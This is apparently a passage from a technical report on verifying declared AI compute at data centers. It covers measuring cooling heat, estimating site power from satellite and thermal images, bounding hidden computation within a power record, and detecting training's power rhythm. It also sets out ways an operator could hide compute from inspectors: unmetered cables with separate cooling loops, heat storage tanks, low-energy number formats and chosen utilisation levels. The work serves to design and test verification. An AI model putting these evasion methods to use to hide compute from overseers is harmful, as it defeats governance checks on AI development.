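Using extra flow to make the measurement less precise would take much more power, because pumping power rises roughly with the cube of the flow. The verifier can also calibrate the two thermometers against each other, since an offset they share cancels out of the temperature difference. The verifier needs to check the coolant too, because many systems add glycol to the water, which lowers its specific heat. If the true specific heat were 5% below the assumed value, the heat estimate would be about 5% too high.

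Nuclear engineers have long used this calculation. Fishman (2024) describes it for a 5-megawatt research reactor at McMaster University in Canada, and Al Anid (2025), in *The Thermal Power Calibration of the SLOWPOKE-2 SMR*, lists compliance with International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards among the reasons to measure a reactor's thermal power accurately. *A New Instrument for the Confirmation of Declared Power Histories*, by Dowdy, Robba and colleagues, describes a monitor that the IAEA built to check declarations of power. Inspectors can leave it at a nuclear plant to record more than three months of hourly readings. It detects neutrons leaking through the reactor's shield, and the number of neutrons is proportional to the thermal power. Inspectors calibrate it during a period when they have confirmed the power by other means. They would need to calibrate a data center's heat sensors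 in a similar way, during a period when they were sure that no undeclared servers were running.

### Finding power that bypasses the meter

A heat measurement barely improves the estimate of total energy if the electricity meter's readings can be trusted. With errors of 0.5% for the meter and 1.7% for the heat, the best weighted average of the two still has an error of 0.48%. The heat measurement becomes useful when some of the power bypasses the meter.

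In the example facility with 16,000 H100s, the servers, switches and electrical losses turn 17.6 megawatts into heat. If all of that heat goes into water and the verifier measures it to within 1.7%, the error is 0.3 megawatts, and the electricity meter adds about 0.1. Again with 5% false alarms and 5% misses, the detection limit for unmetered power is about 1.1 megawatts, enough for roughly 1,100 H100s and their servers. The limit for comparing the meter with the declaration is higher, at 2 megawatts, because the verifier has to predict how much energy the declared work should use.

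Comparing heat with metered electricity can reveal only power that the meter missed. A hidden job on metered servers raises both readings equally, so the comparison would not detect it. An operator who can hide an unmetered power cable may also be able to hide a pipe and give the extra servers their own cooling loop, so inspectors would have to trace both the cables and the pipes.

A meter at the grid connection also misses electricity generated on site. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* puts the gas turbines at Colossus 1, a data center in Memphis run by Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 240 megawatts. The local utility was supplying 150 megawatts in May 2025, so a verifier with only the utility's readings could have missed more than half of the site's supply.

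Infrared cameras can show whether such generators are running. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center had xAI's South Memphis site photographed from the air and counted 35 turbines (*Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*). Days later the city's mayor said that only 15 were running. The center's *Resistance to Elon Musk's xAI facility in South Memphis gets stronger* reports that a second flight, with a thermal camera, showed 33 of them giving off significant heat. Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules* describes similar drone footage from late January 2026 of turbines at xAI's power plant in Southaven, Mississippi.

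Permit records would have been a poor substitute for these flights, because many of the turbines had come online without pre-construction or operating air permits, according to a letter that US Representative Pallone (2026) wrote to Musk. But the turbines in Memphis stood in the open, and the thermal images showed that they were running but not how many megawatts they produced. A generator inside a building would be harder to find with thermal imaging, but the servers it powered would still warm the metered cooling water.

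### What heat cannot distinguish

Heat measurements are much less informative about what kind of work the chips are doing. Large training runs alternate between computing and communicating about once a second. This rhythm can show up in measurements of electrical power, but heat takes time to pass through the chip and its cooler, which smooths the rhythm out.

*Coordinated Cooling and Compute Management for AI Datacenters* (2026) fitted a temperature model to measurements from NVIDIA GPUs running inference. In that model, a GPU's temperature approaches its steady value with a time constant of about 25 seconds (a decay rate of 0.0395 per second). If the GPU's power swung slowly by 300 watts above and below its average, its temperature would swing by about 12 degrees each way. If the power completed one swing every second, the temperature would swing by less than 0.1 degrees, which is smaller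 than the model's errors of 1 to 1.5 degrees.

*HeatCache* (2026) models heat flow through a liquid-cooled server as a chain of four parts: the chip, its package, the coolant and the radiator. Each part stores heat, which smooths the signal further. By the time the water reaches a meter on the building's main pipe, it has also mixed with water from other racks. Cooling controls add more delays and adjustments. For example, the controller in *Job Class Thermal Intent Aware Liquid Cooling Allocation for AI Data Centers* changes the coolant flow before a job starts, so the heat leaving a rack can briefly differ from the heat its chips are producing.

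Changes over hours, such as the start of a long job or a nightly fall in demand for inference, still show up in the cooling load. But a training run and an inference service that draw the same steady power produce the same heat, so the heat balance can't show whether an operator has swapped one for the other.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares the heat leaving a data center with attested AI work. The nearest result comes from computer security. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026) tested whether an attacker who could read temperature, clock speed and GPU power could identify programs on a machine with an Intel processor and an NVIDIA Blackwell GPU. The attacker's classifier identified eight workloads, including an idle processor, matrix multiplication and four image-recognition networks, with 95.8% accuracy. Without GPU power, its F1 score (which combines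 missed and false identifications, where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.958 to 0.842. When other programs shared the machine, the score for the four GPU workloads fell to 0.582.

This is weak evidence for a verifier who measures cooling water, because the readings came from sensors on the chips through the machine's own software. Temperature was also only one of several inputs, and none of the eight workloads was a language model.

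### Air, evaporation, storage and reuse

The 1.7% error applies when all the heat goes into one water loop. Vercellino and colleagues note that advanced AI facilities typically use either full liquid cooling or a mixture of liquid and air. In a mixed system, water may cool the GPUs while fans cool the memory and power supplies. A verifier who measured only the water would miss the heat removed by air, including all the heat from any undeclared servers that used only air cooling.

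The same formula applies to air, but its inputs are harder to measure. Air has about a quarter of the specific heat of water and a far lower density, so removing 10 megawatts with a 10-degree rise takes around 830 cubic meters of air a second, compared with about a quarter of a cubic meter of water. Air also moves unevenly through large openings. *ETCInfer* estimates the flow through a server from its fans' specifications and the resistance of the case, and assumes the air inside is well mixed. That assumption is convenient for scheduling jobs but risky for verification. With an assumed error of 5% in airflow and half a degree in each average temperature, the heat estimate has an error of 8.7%, five times that of the water example. Buildings that draw in outside air and blow it straight out again have no water loop that the verifier could measure instead.

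Evaporation removes heat without a matching rise in temperature. Evaporating one kilogram of water per second absorbs about 2.4 megawatts, so an air-cooled hall that sprays water into its airflow can release much more heat than the verifier would calculate from air temperature alone. The verifier would also have to measure humidity or water consumption. Cooling towers are less of a problem, because the verifier can measure the water before it reaches the tower.

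Sensor position also matters where a site uses chillers, which work like large refrigerators. The compressor's electricity ends up in the heat that the chiller releases outdoors. A chiller that uses 2 megawatts of electricity to remove 10 megawatts of heat from the servers releases 12 megawatts of heat, and comparing that figure with server power alone would produce a false alarm. Pumps and sunlight on the building can also add heat.

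An operator can delay the release of heat by storing it in a tank of water, much as batteries can smooth an electrical load. A tank of 860 cubic meters that warms by 10 degrees absorbs 10 megawatt-hours, which could hide 1 megawatt for ten hours. Once the tank is warm, the operator has to cool it again. Averaged over 30 days, 10 megawatt-hours is only 14 kilowatts, so long comparisons remove most of this error if the verifier knows the tank's temperature at the start and end.

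If a data center pipes warm water to nearby homes or a greenhouse, that heat is permanently lost from the measurement unless the verifier also has a flow meter and thermometers on that pipe. The missing heat lowers the reading and could cancel out the heat from undeclared servers.

### Estimating load from outside the building

A verifier without access to a site can still count its cooling equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a model that estimates the capacity of each chiller or cooling tower from its type, floor area and the number and diameter of its fans. The group derived the relationships from the specifications of hundreds of products. It then calculates

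computing power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = computing power × peak PUE.

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE is the ratio of a facility's maximum power to that of its computing equipment. Its default value is 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for others. For one Google building in Omaha, the model estimated the capacity of seven cooling towers at 210.5 megawatts, close to the figure of about 212 megawatts calculated from the water flow in a permit document.

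Most estimates are less exact. Product specifications suggest that the true capacity could be as much as twice or as little as half what the model predicts. Epoch AI found that estimates fell between 77% and 118% of reference values, such as those based on chip counts, and concluded from further analysis that 80% of power estimates are within a factor of 1.4. Some of this agreement exists because the group tuned the model on the reference data after initially finding larger errors. For an estimate of 20 megawatts, a factor of 1.4 gives a range of 14 to 28 megawatts, which is far too wide to reveal the 1- or 2-megawatt loads that instruments inside the building might detect.

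Errors can be much larger if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. When Epoch AI applied its cooling-tower model to Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the result was 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. The units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. The model also doesn't cover Amazon's standard data centers, which can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious external fans.

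The model also estimates capacity rather than use. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that an analyst can count cooling towers but can't determine their fan speed. Its case study of Colossus 1 identifies cooling towers and air-cooled chillers around the main building. Epoch AI's calculations from this equipment give about 200–500 megawatts. The published expected capacity is 300 megawatts, but the range would also fit a site with 200 megawatts more than that. The study's author had worked on Epoch AI's satellite analysis, so this isn't an independent test of the method.

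Cooling capacity can still limit what an operator could plausibly be running. 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reports that Epoch AI found only 350 megawatts of cooling at a site that Musk had just said was at the 1-gigawatt scale. If that estimate was even roughly right, the site could not have removed a sustained gigawatt of heat at the time, though it has grown since.

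The Federation's other case is about construction rather than heat. Khazna, the developer of a planned 100-megawatt data center in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, announced in October 2024 that work had begun, and satellite images from that month support this. In April 2025 the company said the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month shows unfinished foundations, and the steelwork appears to have been only nearing completion in August. The Federation acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures". Such images can show whether a declared building exists and when it might start operating, but they can't measure its load.

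Satellites are also one of the few ways to look for undeclared sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* argues that the massive chillers of large AI data centers are hard to hide. Smaller sites are easier to hide. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a 10-megawatt facility can fit in a building of about 2,000 square meters, where an array of cooling towers would look out of place. At 1 megawatt, the chillers resemble those on hospitals and hotels. At 100 kilowatts, the facility fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units. They cite a satellite-image classifier that found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size.

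Infrared images could add evidence that a site is operating. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centers may stand out because constant computing and cooling keep them within a narrow temperature range all day. Epoch AI already uses thermal images from drones to help determine when sites are running. The Federation leaves thermal satellite images to future research and mentions HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that has a resolution of up to 3.5 meters. At that resolution, one of the 5.5-meter fans in Omaha would be less than two pixels wide.

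Converting such an image into megawatts would be difficult, because most of the heat leaves in moving air or water vapor and a roof's temperature also depends on sun and wind. Even the basic warming effect is disputed. One study of NASA satellite data found that the land surface warmed by about 2 degrees on average when data centers came online, but Masley, a blogger who examined its method, argues that the effect isn't real. New roofs and asphalt can warm a former field before the servers are turned on.

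## How much hidden computation a power record cannot exclude

The detection limits for site meters and submeters allow for honest mistakes in the prediction, such as a wrong figure for cooling. A cheating operator can also make the prediction wrong on purpose, by changing how much energy each operation uses. Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much computation an operator could hide this way even if the meter were perfect. For an NVIDIA A100, the data-center GPU that preceded the H100, they put the worst case between 0.41 and 1.16 times what the chip could do in the declared number format. Under several further restrictions, the upper figure falls to 0.059.

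To estimate a chip's operations per joule, Baker and colleagues suggested assuming that the operator runs each job as fast as possible. That assumption suits an honest operator, but one hiding work may prefer settings that save energy.

### One power record, many workloads

The meter measures only P in the equation P = r × F + P₀. Suppose a chip draws 300 watts, of which 100 are overhead. The other 200 watts could come from 100 trillion operations a second at 2 picojoules each (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule) or from 200 trillion at 1 picojoule. The verifier can't calculate the number of operations from the reading, however accurate the meter is. If r and P₀ can change freely from moment to moment, even a more detailed record gives the verifier only a range of possible totals.

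Kimpson and colleagues assume that the verifier can trust the meter and that the declared work really ran. They assume the operator can't forge the meter's readings, and they leave its random noise out of the calculation because it averages out. A real site adds systematic errors in cooling and conversion losses. The verifier has to confirm separately that the declared work ran, by re-execution or a cryptographic proof.

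The operator controls everything else, including the number format, the clock speed, the values in the calculation and the chip's idle states. The hidden-compute bound is

β = most hidden operations that fit the record ÷ operations the machine could do in that time in the declared format

A β of 0.5 means the verifier can't exclude hidden work equal to half the machine's capacity. The count covers every operation the chip executes, including recomputation, because all of them use energy.

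### What determines the energy of an operation

Each time a circuit switches, it uses energy in proportion to its capacitance and to the square of the supply voltage. Kimpson and colleagues split the energy per operation into four factors:

r = κ × α × C × V²

κ depends on the number format, α on how many bits switch as the values pass through the circuits, and C on how far the data travels. V is the supply voltage. The clock speed cancels out because doubling it doubles both the switching power and the number of operations, but it still matters indirectly, since chips raise their voltage to run faster.

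To measure the factors, the researchers had one A100 multiply 2,048 × 2,048 matrices in 60 combinations of five number formats, six kinds of values and two memory arrangements. Each multiplication takes about 17 billion operations (2 × 2,048³), and dividing the measured energy by that number gives the energy per operation.

| Factor | Most expensive ÷ cheapest | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 | Measured |
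| Values in the matrices | 1.88 | Measured |
| Distance the data travels | 1.04 | Measured |
| Voltage | About 1.5 | Assumed |

Of the combinations, 8-bit integers that were all zero used the least energy, at 0.786 picojoules per operation. 32-bit numbers whose bits switched as often as possible used the most, at 19.5 picojoules, or 24.8 times as much. The three measured factors multiply to 26.5, which is close to 24.8, so together they explain the range well. The researchers couldn't measure the voltage factor because they couldn't set the clock speed on the computing cluster. They assumed the voltage can vary by about 10% either way, which gives a factor of (1.1 ÷ 0.9)² ≈ 1.5.

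The values being multiplied affect a chip's power draw even when the number of multiplications stays the same, because fewer circuits switch when successive values share most of their bits. Bhalachandra and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, found that power rose quickly once more than about 6% of a matrix was random. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a report on software for training language models, random matrices drew 67% more power on an A100 than matrices with fixed values.

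The same report describes a test on a B300, a GPU two generations newer. Replacing random weights with zeros cut the time for one kind of matrix multiplication by 39%. This may be because a chip at its power limit lowers its clock speed, so work that needs less energy finishes sooner. If so, an operator could free up machine time as well as energy by using values that need less energy to process. But the test was a single run without power readings, so it doesn't establish the cause.

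The small factor for data movement applies to large matrix multiplications, which use each number many times after fetching it from memory. Kimpson and colleagues expect a much larger factor for work that reuses data less. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026), which estimates the energy of inference on H100s, assumes 0.52 picojoules for a 16-bit operation and 11.68 for each bit that moves through main memory. At those values, fetching one 16-bit weight takes 187 picojoules, about as much as 360 operations. A chip that generates text for a few users at a time uses each fetched weight only a few times, so its energy per operation can be many times higher than in training. If the operator declares inference, the verifier therefore also needs to know how many requests the chip handled together.

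Even for honest work of one type, a fixed energy per operation gives only an approximate estimate of energy use. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on NVIDIA's B200 with matrix multiplications and related programs. The estimates differed from the measured energy by 5.9% on average and by 25% at worst. In one multiplication, moving data took 17.9% of the energy. The paper's own model had an average error of 0.69%, but it uses counts of events inside the chip, such as the bytes that travel along each internal path. A verifier could get those counts by running the work on trusted hardware, or from signed counters if chips had them.

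### The energy cap and the capacity cap

Over any period, the machine's total energy is

E = r(declared) × N(declared) + r(hidden) × N(hidden) + E₀

where N is a number of operations and E₀ is the overhead energy. The verifier knows N(declared) but knows the energy per declared operation and the overhead only within ranges.

To avoid accusing an honest operator, the verifier has to accept any total up to the declared work at its highest energy plus the highest overhead. A cheating operator can run the declared work at its lowest energy, keep the overhead low and spend the difference on hidden work. Dividing that difference by the lowest energy of a hidden operation gives the most hidden work the energy allows:

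N(hidden) ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × N(declared) + ΔE₀] ÷ r_hidden

ΔE₀ is the width of the range for overhead energy. Dividing both sides by the machine's capacity in the declared format gives

energy cap = h × (r_high − r_low) ÷ r_hidden + ΔP₀ ÷ (r_hidden × F_max)

where h is the declared utilisation (the share of that capacity the declared work uses), ΔP₀ is the width of the overhead range in watts and F_max is the machine's peak speed in the declared format.

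The hidden work also has to fit on the machine. The declared work takes up at least a fraction h of the time, which leaves at most 1 − h. If the hidden work uses a format that runs γ times as fast as the declared one,

capacity cap = (1 − h) × γ

The bound β is the smaller of the two caps. Declaring more work raises the cap set by uncertainty, because the same uncertainty per operation applies to more operations. It also lowers the cap set by machine time, because less time is left for hidden work, and at full declared utilisation β is zero. The operator chooses the utilisation, so Kimpson and colleagues report β at its highest point, where the two caps are equal.

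### From the A100 measurements to 1.16

The main calculation assumes that the operator declares work in fp16, a 16-bit floating-point format common in AI, and that the verifier has confirmed the format. In the matrix tests, each fp16 operation used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules.

How much work an operator can hide depends on the extra energy each added operation uses, because the chip draws idle power anyway. The researchers ran a fixed amount of fp16 work in a 10-second window and added increasing amounts of other multiplications, with all inputs set to zero. Total energy rose linearly, by 0.53 picojoules per added 8-bit integer (int8) operation and 0.77 per added fp16 operation. They used the lower confidence limits, 0.51 and 0.76, to avoid understating how much an operator could hide.

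The overhead range comes from measurements of an idle A100 in five states, from cold to just after heavy work. The chip drew between 62.9 and 96.2 watts. The researchers widened this by 5% at each end to allow for sensor error, giving a range of 41.2 watts. The highest reading came right after heavy work, and the power fell to 76.5 watts over the next few measurements. Using the median for each state would have given a range of 23.9 watts, but an operator could deliberately keep a chip in the high-power state.

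An A100's published peak is 312 trillion fp16 operations or 624 trillion int8 operations a second, so γ is 2. Suppose the declared work uses 42% of the fp16 capacity for 10 seconds, which is 1.31 × 10^15 operations. At 2.19 picojoules each they would take 2,870 joules, and at 1.10 they take 1,441. The difference, with rounding, is 1,428 joules, and the overhead range adds another 412. The operator can therefore spend 1,840 joules on hidden work, enough for 3.61 × 10^15 operations at 0.51 picojoules. The remaining 5.8 seconds have room for about the same number. The chip's fp16 capacity over the whole 10 seconds is 3.12 × 10^15 operations, so

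β = 3.61 ÷ 3.12 ≈ 1.16.

The result exceeds one because β is measured in units of fp16 capacity, and the hidden work runs in a format that is twice as fast. The declared work takes 42% of the time and the hidden work takes the other 58%, so the chip stays within its physical limits.

The same formulas give β at other levels of declared utilisation:

| Declared utilisation | Energy cap | Capacity cap | β |
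|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 60% | 1.54 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 80% | 1.97 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 2.39 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The worst case occurs at a declared utilisation close to that of ordinary training, which Baker and colleagues put at about 50%, so the verifier can't treat such a declaration as suspicious. A declared utilisation of 90% would reduce β to 0.2, but few jobs run that efficiently. The capacity cap is a generous estimate of how much computation the operator could hide, because it counts all the time the declared work would not need at peak speed, including time that chips in an honest job spend waiting for data.

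If the hidden work must also use fp16, its energy per operation rises to 0.76 picojoules and γ falls to 1. The highest β is then 0.66, at a declared utilisation of 34%. Kimpson and colleagues think the fp16 restriction is reasonable when the concern is hidden training, because they don't consider int8 a viable format for training a frontier model from scratch.

That restriction is less secure on newer chips, which also handle 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point numbers. The software in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* can use an 8-bit floating-point format for parts of training. *Microbenchmarking NVIDIA's Blackwell Architecture* (2025) reports speeds of about 965 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers, 1,925 trillion for 8-bit and 3,850 trillion for 4-bit. Hidden 4-bit work would run four times as fast as declared 16-bit work. A γ of 4 would raise β from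 1.16 to about 1.56 if the A100's energy figures were otherwise unchanged.

### What a test schedule could hide

The figure of 1.16 combines the least energy-intensive declared work, the lowest overhead and the least energy-intensive hidden work, but a single run may not be able to achieve all three. For example, the lowest overhead reading came from a cold chip, while a chip fully occupied with declared and hidden work would be warm. The published peak speeds are also higher than the 247 trillion fp16 and 308 trillion int8 operations a second that the researchers measured. With the measured speeds, β is 0.91.

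To find how much computation an operator could demonstrably hide, they compared two kinds of run on another A100. One performed only the declared work. The other performed the same number of declared operations plus hidden ones, using about the same total energy. A run passed the check if its energy was no more than three standard deviations above the average for honest runs. The largest hidden loads that passed were 19%, 29% and 41% of the chip's fp16 capacity, at declared utilisations of 10%, 15% and 21.6% respectively.

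At 21.6% the formulas allow up to 0.72, so the test schedule reached a little over half the bound. The most energy-intensive repeat came within 0.86% of the alarm threshold, so the result was close to the limit of what would pass. Above a declared utilisation of about 24%, the declared and hidden work no longer fitted into the window at the speeds these programs achieved. A better-optimised schedule might hide more.

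The amount of useful hidden work would probably be smaller. The hidden operations in this test used about 0.54 picojoules each, close to the energy needed to multiply zeros, which produces nothing useful. The researchers measured at least 2.53 picojoules per operation for real language-model layers in int8. At that rate, the energy used for a hidden amount of 0.41 would be enough for only about 0.09.

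### Adding attested facts and re-execution

Kimpson and colleagues then add restrictions one at a time. Some would come from better evidence, and others are assumptions about what a cheating operator would do.

| Restriction, added to those above it | Source | What it changes | Highest β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared number format confirmed | Re-execution or another proof that the work ran | Declared work costs 1.10–2.19 picojoules per operation | 1.16 |
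| Clock speed and memory use observed | Attested readings, locked clocks or outside sensors | Removes the voltage and data-movement factors | Not calculated |
| Energy of the declared work measured | Re-execution | Uncertainty falls to 0.05 picojoules | 0.34 |
| Hidden work costs as much as real model layers | Assumption about the operator's aims | Hidden operations cost 2.53 picojoules instead of 0.51 | 0.071 |
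| Chip is never cold | Assumption about the chip's state | Overhead range falls from 41.2 to 31.3 watts | 0.059 |

Today's attestations establish the chip's model, which the verifier needs to look up peak speeds and choose matching hardware for re-execution, but they don't cover the number format or clock speed. Without a confirmed format, the declared work could use anywhere from 0.786 to 19.5 picojoules per operation, so even the bound of 1.16 depends on evidence that attestation doesn't yet provide.

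**Clock and voltage.** A verifier could establish a chip's clock speed through signed clock readings in the attestation, a rule that locks the clocks at a fixed speed, or an antenna beside the rack, since circuits emit radio waves at their clock frequency. None of these is ready for use. Kimpson and colleagues note that a table for each chip model gives the voltage at each clock speed. For at least one GPU, the verifier would also have to know the temperature. Liu and colleagues found that the RTX PRO 6000, an NVIDIA workstation card, switches between two voltage curves as its temperature changes. On the B200, they found that voltage changes little at low clock speeds and rises steeply near the maximum, so an operator trying to save energy would gain most from the first reduction below top speed.

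**Re-execution.** Re-running the declared work with the original data lets the verifier measure its energy directly. This removes the uncertainty about the values in the calculation, leaving only the difference between the verifier's chips and the operator's. When Kimpson and colleagues repeated their measurements on three more A100s, the results agreed to within 2–3%. They assumed a remaining uncertainty of 0.05 picojoules per operation, which gives a β of 0.34. Their example for hardware from different makers uses 0.2 picojoules, which gives a β of 0.54.

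Re-execution is much less useful if the verifier doesn't know the operator's clock speed. The operator could have run the same work at a different voltage, which could change the energy by a factor of about 1.5, so β stays near 1. Reducing β to 0.34 therefore requires a clock measurement that nobody can yet make reliably in a data center.

Three extra cards are also a small sample. Sinha, Guliani and colleagues (2022), in *Not All GPUs Are Created Equal*, tested more than 90% of the GPUs in several large clusters. Performance varied by 8% on average and by up to 22% among GPUs of the same model, and some were 1.5 times slower than the median. They attribute the variation to manufacturing differences and power management. Liu and colleagues show that when a chip is at its power limit, a job's running time is roughly proportional to the energy the job needs, so an 8% difference in speed can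 mean a similar difference in energy. If the uncertainty were 8% of 2 picojoules, β would be about 0.5 instead of 0.34. Testing many cards and using their average would reduce the uncertainty.

Two other factors limit how well one run's energy predicts another's. *PACER* (2026) reports that the same matrix multiplication can produce different power fluctuations depending on which program ran just before it, because the chip is still adjusting its clock speed. These fluctuations may matter less for a long job's total energy. Liu and colleagues had to calibrate their model for each card and for the kind of data it processed. The verifier would therefore need the operator's actual weights and inputs, because random substitutes could give the wrong energy.

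**Energy used by useful work.** The fall from 0.34 to 0.071 depends on assuming that each hidden operation uses at least 2.53 picojoules, which no instrument enforces. Kimpson and colleagues converted one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, to int8 and ran it on real text. Each added operation used 2.54 picojoules in one configuration and 3.21 in another. The assumed minimum is the lower confidence limit of the first figure. It is about five times the energy used to multiply zeros, so the same unexplained energy covers about a fifth as many operations. Kimpson and colleagues don't claim that all useful computing uses this much energy, and an operator whose useful workload used less per operation could hide more than 0.071.

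**Overhead.** Finally, idle readings from a chip with no program or data loaded can be left out, because the chip could not have been in that state during a period full of declared and hidden work. This lowers β to 0.059, about 70% of which is still due to overhead. If a trusted on-site instrument measured the overhead directly, the range would shrink to about 8.5 watts and β to 0.030.

One A100 running at its fp16 peak for 90 days could perform 2.4 × 10^21 operations. The EU's legal threshold is 10^25. If every chip at a site could hide the same share of its capacity, hiding that many operations in that time would take roughly 3,600 A100s at a β of 1.16, 12,000 at 0.34 and 70,000 at 0.059. So even under all the restrictions, a large enough site could hide a run above the threshold.

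### How far the figures carry

All the energy measurements come from A100s in one cluster with one version of the driver software. The formulas apply to other chips, but the values of β don't. Newer chips would differ in energy use, support more number formats and run at a different range of clock speeds.

The missing voltage measurements affect even the A100 results. During the matrix tests, the chip kept its clock between 1,335 and 1,410 megahertz. An operator can choose from a wider range of clock speeds, so the energy range for declared work is probably wider than 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules. If voltage raised the upper end by a factor of 1.5, to about 3.3 picojoules, the highest β would rise from 1.16 to about 1.45. Hidden operations might also use less energy at a lower voltage. So 1.16 is an upper bound only for an operator who stays near the tested clock speeds.

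The researchers also read energy from the A100's built-in counter, which they trusted as a laboratory instrument. NVIDIA publishes no accuracy figure for it, so they took the 5% allowance from the documentation for much older GPUs. A real verifier would use a meter on the power cable, which has its own calibration error and also measures conversion losses and cooling. The calibration error and these extra loads would widen the range for overhead. If that range doubled to 82 watts per chip, the bound after re-execution would rise from 0.34 to about 0.59.

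Kimpson and colleagues do not extend the formula to a whole data center, which they call an open question. The hidden capacity depends on how the operator divides the declared work among thousands of chips and number formats. The 90-day calculation treats a site as many copies of one A100.

A verifier may be able to do better than these bounds, which use only total energy. Chips have a top speed at every moment and limits on how quickly their power can rise, and their clock controls respond in characteristic ways. An operator may also have declared when each job would run. Kimpson and colleagues expect that a verifier who models these constraints could learn more from a detailed power record than from its total. The pattern over time can also provide information about what kind of work the chips were doing.

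## Finding the rhythm of training in a facility's power

Training a large model makes thousands of chips raise and lower their power together. If an operator trains a model instead of running the declared inference, the second-to-second power readings can therefore differ from those expected, even if the total energy matches the declaration. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, by Kimpson, Baker and Graham, describes a way to find this rhythm with a single meter on the site's supply. In simulated power records where the operator made no attempt to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of five-minute windows of training, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

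### Why training has a rhythm

Developers usually train large models synchronously. In each iteration, every GPU processes its own share of the data and calculates how the weights should change. The GPUs then combine their results over the network, and none can start the next iteration until all have finished. They draw high power while they compute and usually less while they communicate, an alternation called the iteration cadence.

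Most power fluctuations in a large building average out, but the swings from training don't. *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains that all the chips wait at the same point, so the power of thousands of them rises and falls together. When 10,000 chips move in step, their total power swings 10,000 times as much as one chip's, compared with about 100 times (the square root of 10,000) if they rose and fell at random moments. At Meta, Ardestani and colleagues found that the power peaks of different GPUs and racks were only milliseconds apart during synchronous training, too little to blur a cycle of about a second.

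Ko and Zhu (2025) modelled the cycle in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* to study its effects on the electricity grid. The published measurements they used show a rhythm of about one cycle a second (1 hertz, or Hz). Computing takes up 55–80% of each cycle, and power falls by about 30% during communication. In the 20-megawatt example facility, a 30% drop in the 12.1 megawatts that training adds would be a swing of 3.6 megawatts.

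A power spectrum shows how strongly a record oscillates at each frequency. A load that repeats once a second produces a narrow peak at 1 Hz, which engineers call a line.

Inference has no such common clock, because requests arrive at different times and need answers of different lengths. At every step, a modern server produces one token (a word or part of a word) per request and adds and removes requests, so the work per step keeps changing. *Smoothing the Ramp, Not the Peak* (2026) likewise attributes the fluctuations in inference power to differences between requests rather than to synchronised phases of computing. These fluctuations should spread over many frequencies in the spectrum instead of forming a line.

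### The simulated facility

In the facility that Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated, one main job accounts for 90% of the AI workload's peak power. Four small training runs share another 5%, and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The researchers replaced the main job with inference to represent an honest operator, but left the small jobs running. The honest site therefore still produces faint lines, which the test has to distinguish from the strong line of a main training job.

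The training runs follow Ko and Zhu's model. Each run repeats its iterations at a rate between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz, depending on the AI model, the batch size and the hardware. Individual iterations vary in length by about 10%.

The researchers added a slow drift to the main run's cadence. Every GPU waits for the slowest one, so a single overheating chip or congested cable delays the whole run. They cite studies in which such faults cut throughput by tens of percent for tens of seconds to hours, and another in which temperature changes over a day shifted throughput by 1–2%. In the simulation, the cadence wanders around its average and stays similar for about 50 iterations at a time.

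Ko and Zhu did not model inference, so the researchers built their own model of it. The model has a constant load of half the peak, plus random fluctuations between 0.1 and 4 Hz that represent producing tokens and vary in strength over several seconds. Short bursts at random moments represent processing new prompts. The researchers made the fluctuations large so that inference would have more power than training in the range of frequencies they search. But the inference spectrum is much flatter. The line in the training spectrum stands out from its surroundings about ten times as strongly as anything in the inference spectrum.

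### Following a line that moves

A test that looks for a sharp peak at one frequency works only if the cadence stays constant. If the cadence drifts during the measurement, the peak spreads over many frequencies and becomes lower. The researchers therefore adapted a method that sonar operators use to follow the sound of a moving vessel and physicists use to search for gravitational waves.

They divide a five-minute record into frames of 16 seconds, each overlapping the next by half, which gives 36 frames. For each frame they calculate the strength of 23 frequency bins between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, spaced 0.0625 Hz apart. The result is a spectrogram, a map of how the spectrum changes over time. Each bin then gets a contrast value:

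L = ln(strength of the bin ÷ median strength of all 23 bins in that frame)

Dividing by the median means that a general rise in power doesn't look like a line.

The next step is to find the best path through the map, choosing one bin per frame. The path gains the contrast of every bin it passes through and loses one point for each bin it moves up or down between frames:

V = (sum of L along the path − total number of bins moved) ÷ number of frames

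Suppose the line is 20 times as strong as the median, which gives a contrast of 3.0, and moves up by one bin. A path that follows it gains 3.0 minus a penalty of 1 for moving, or 2.0, while a path that stays behind in an ordinary bin gains about 0. A random fluctuation only twice as strong as the median has a contrast of 0.7, which is less than the penalty for moving to it. The best path therefore follows a strong line as it drifts, but it can't build up a high score by jumping between scattered fluctuations.

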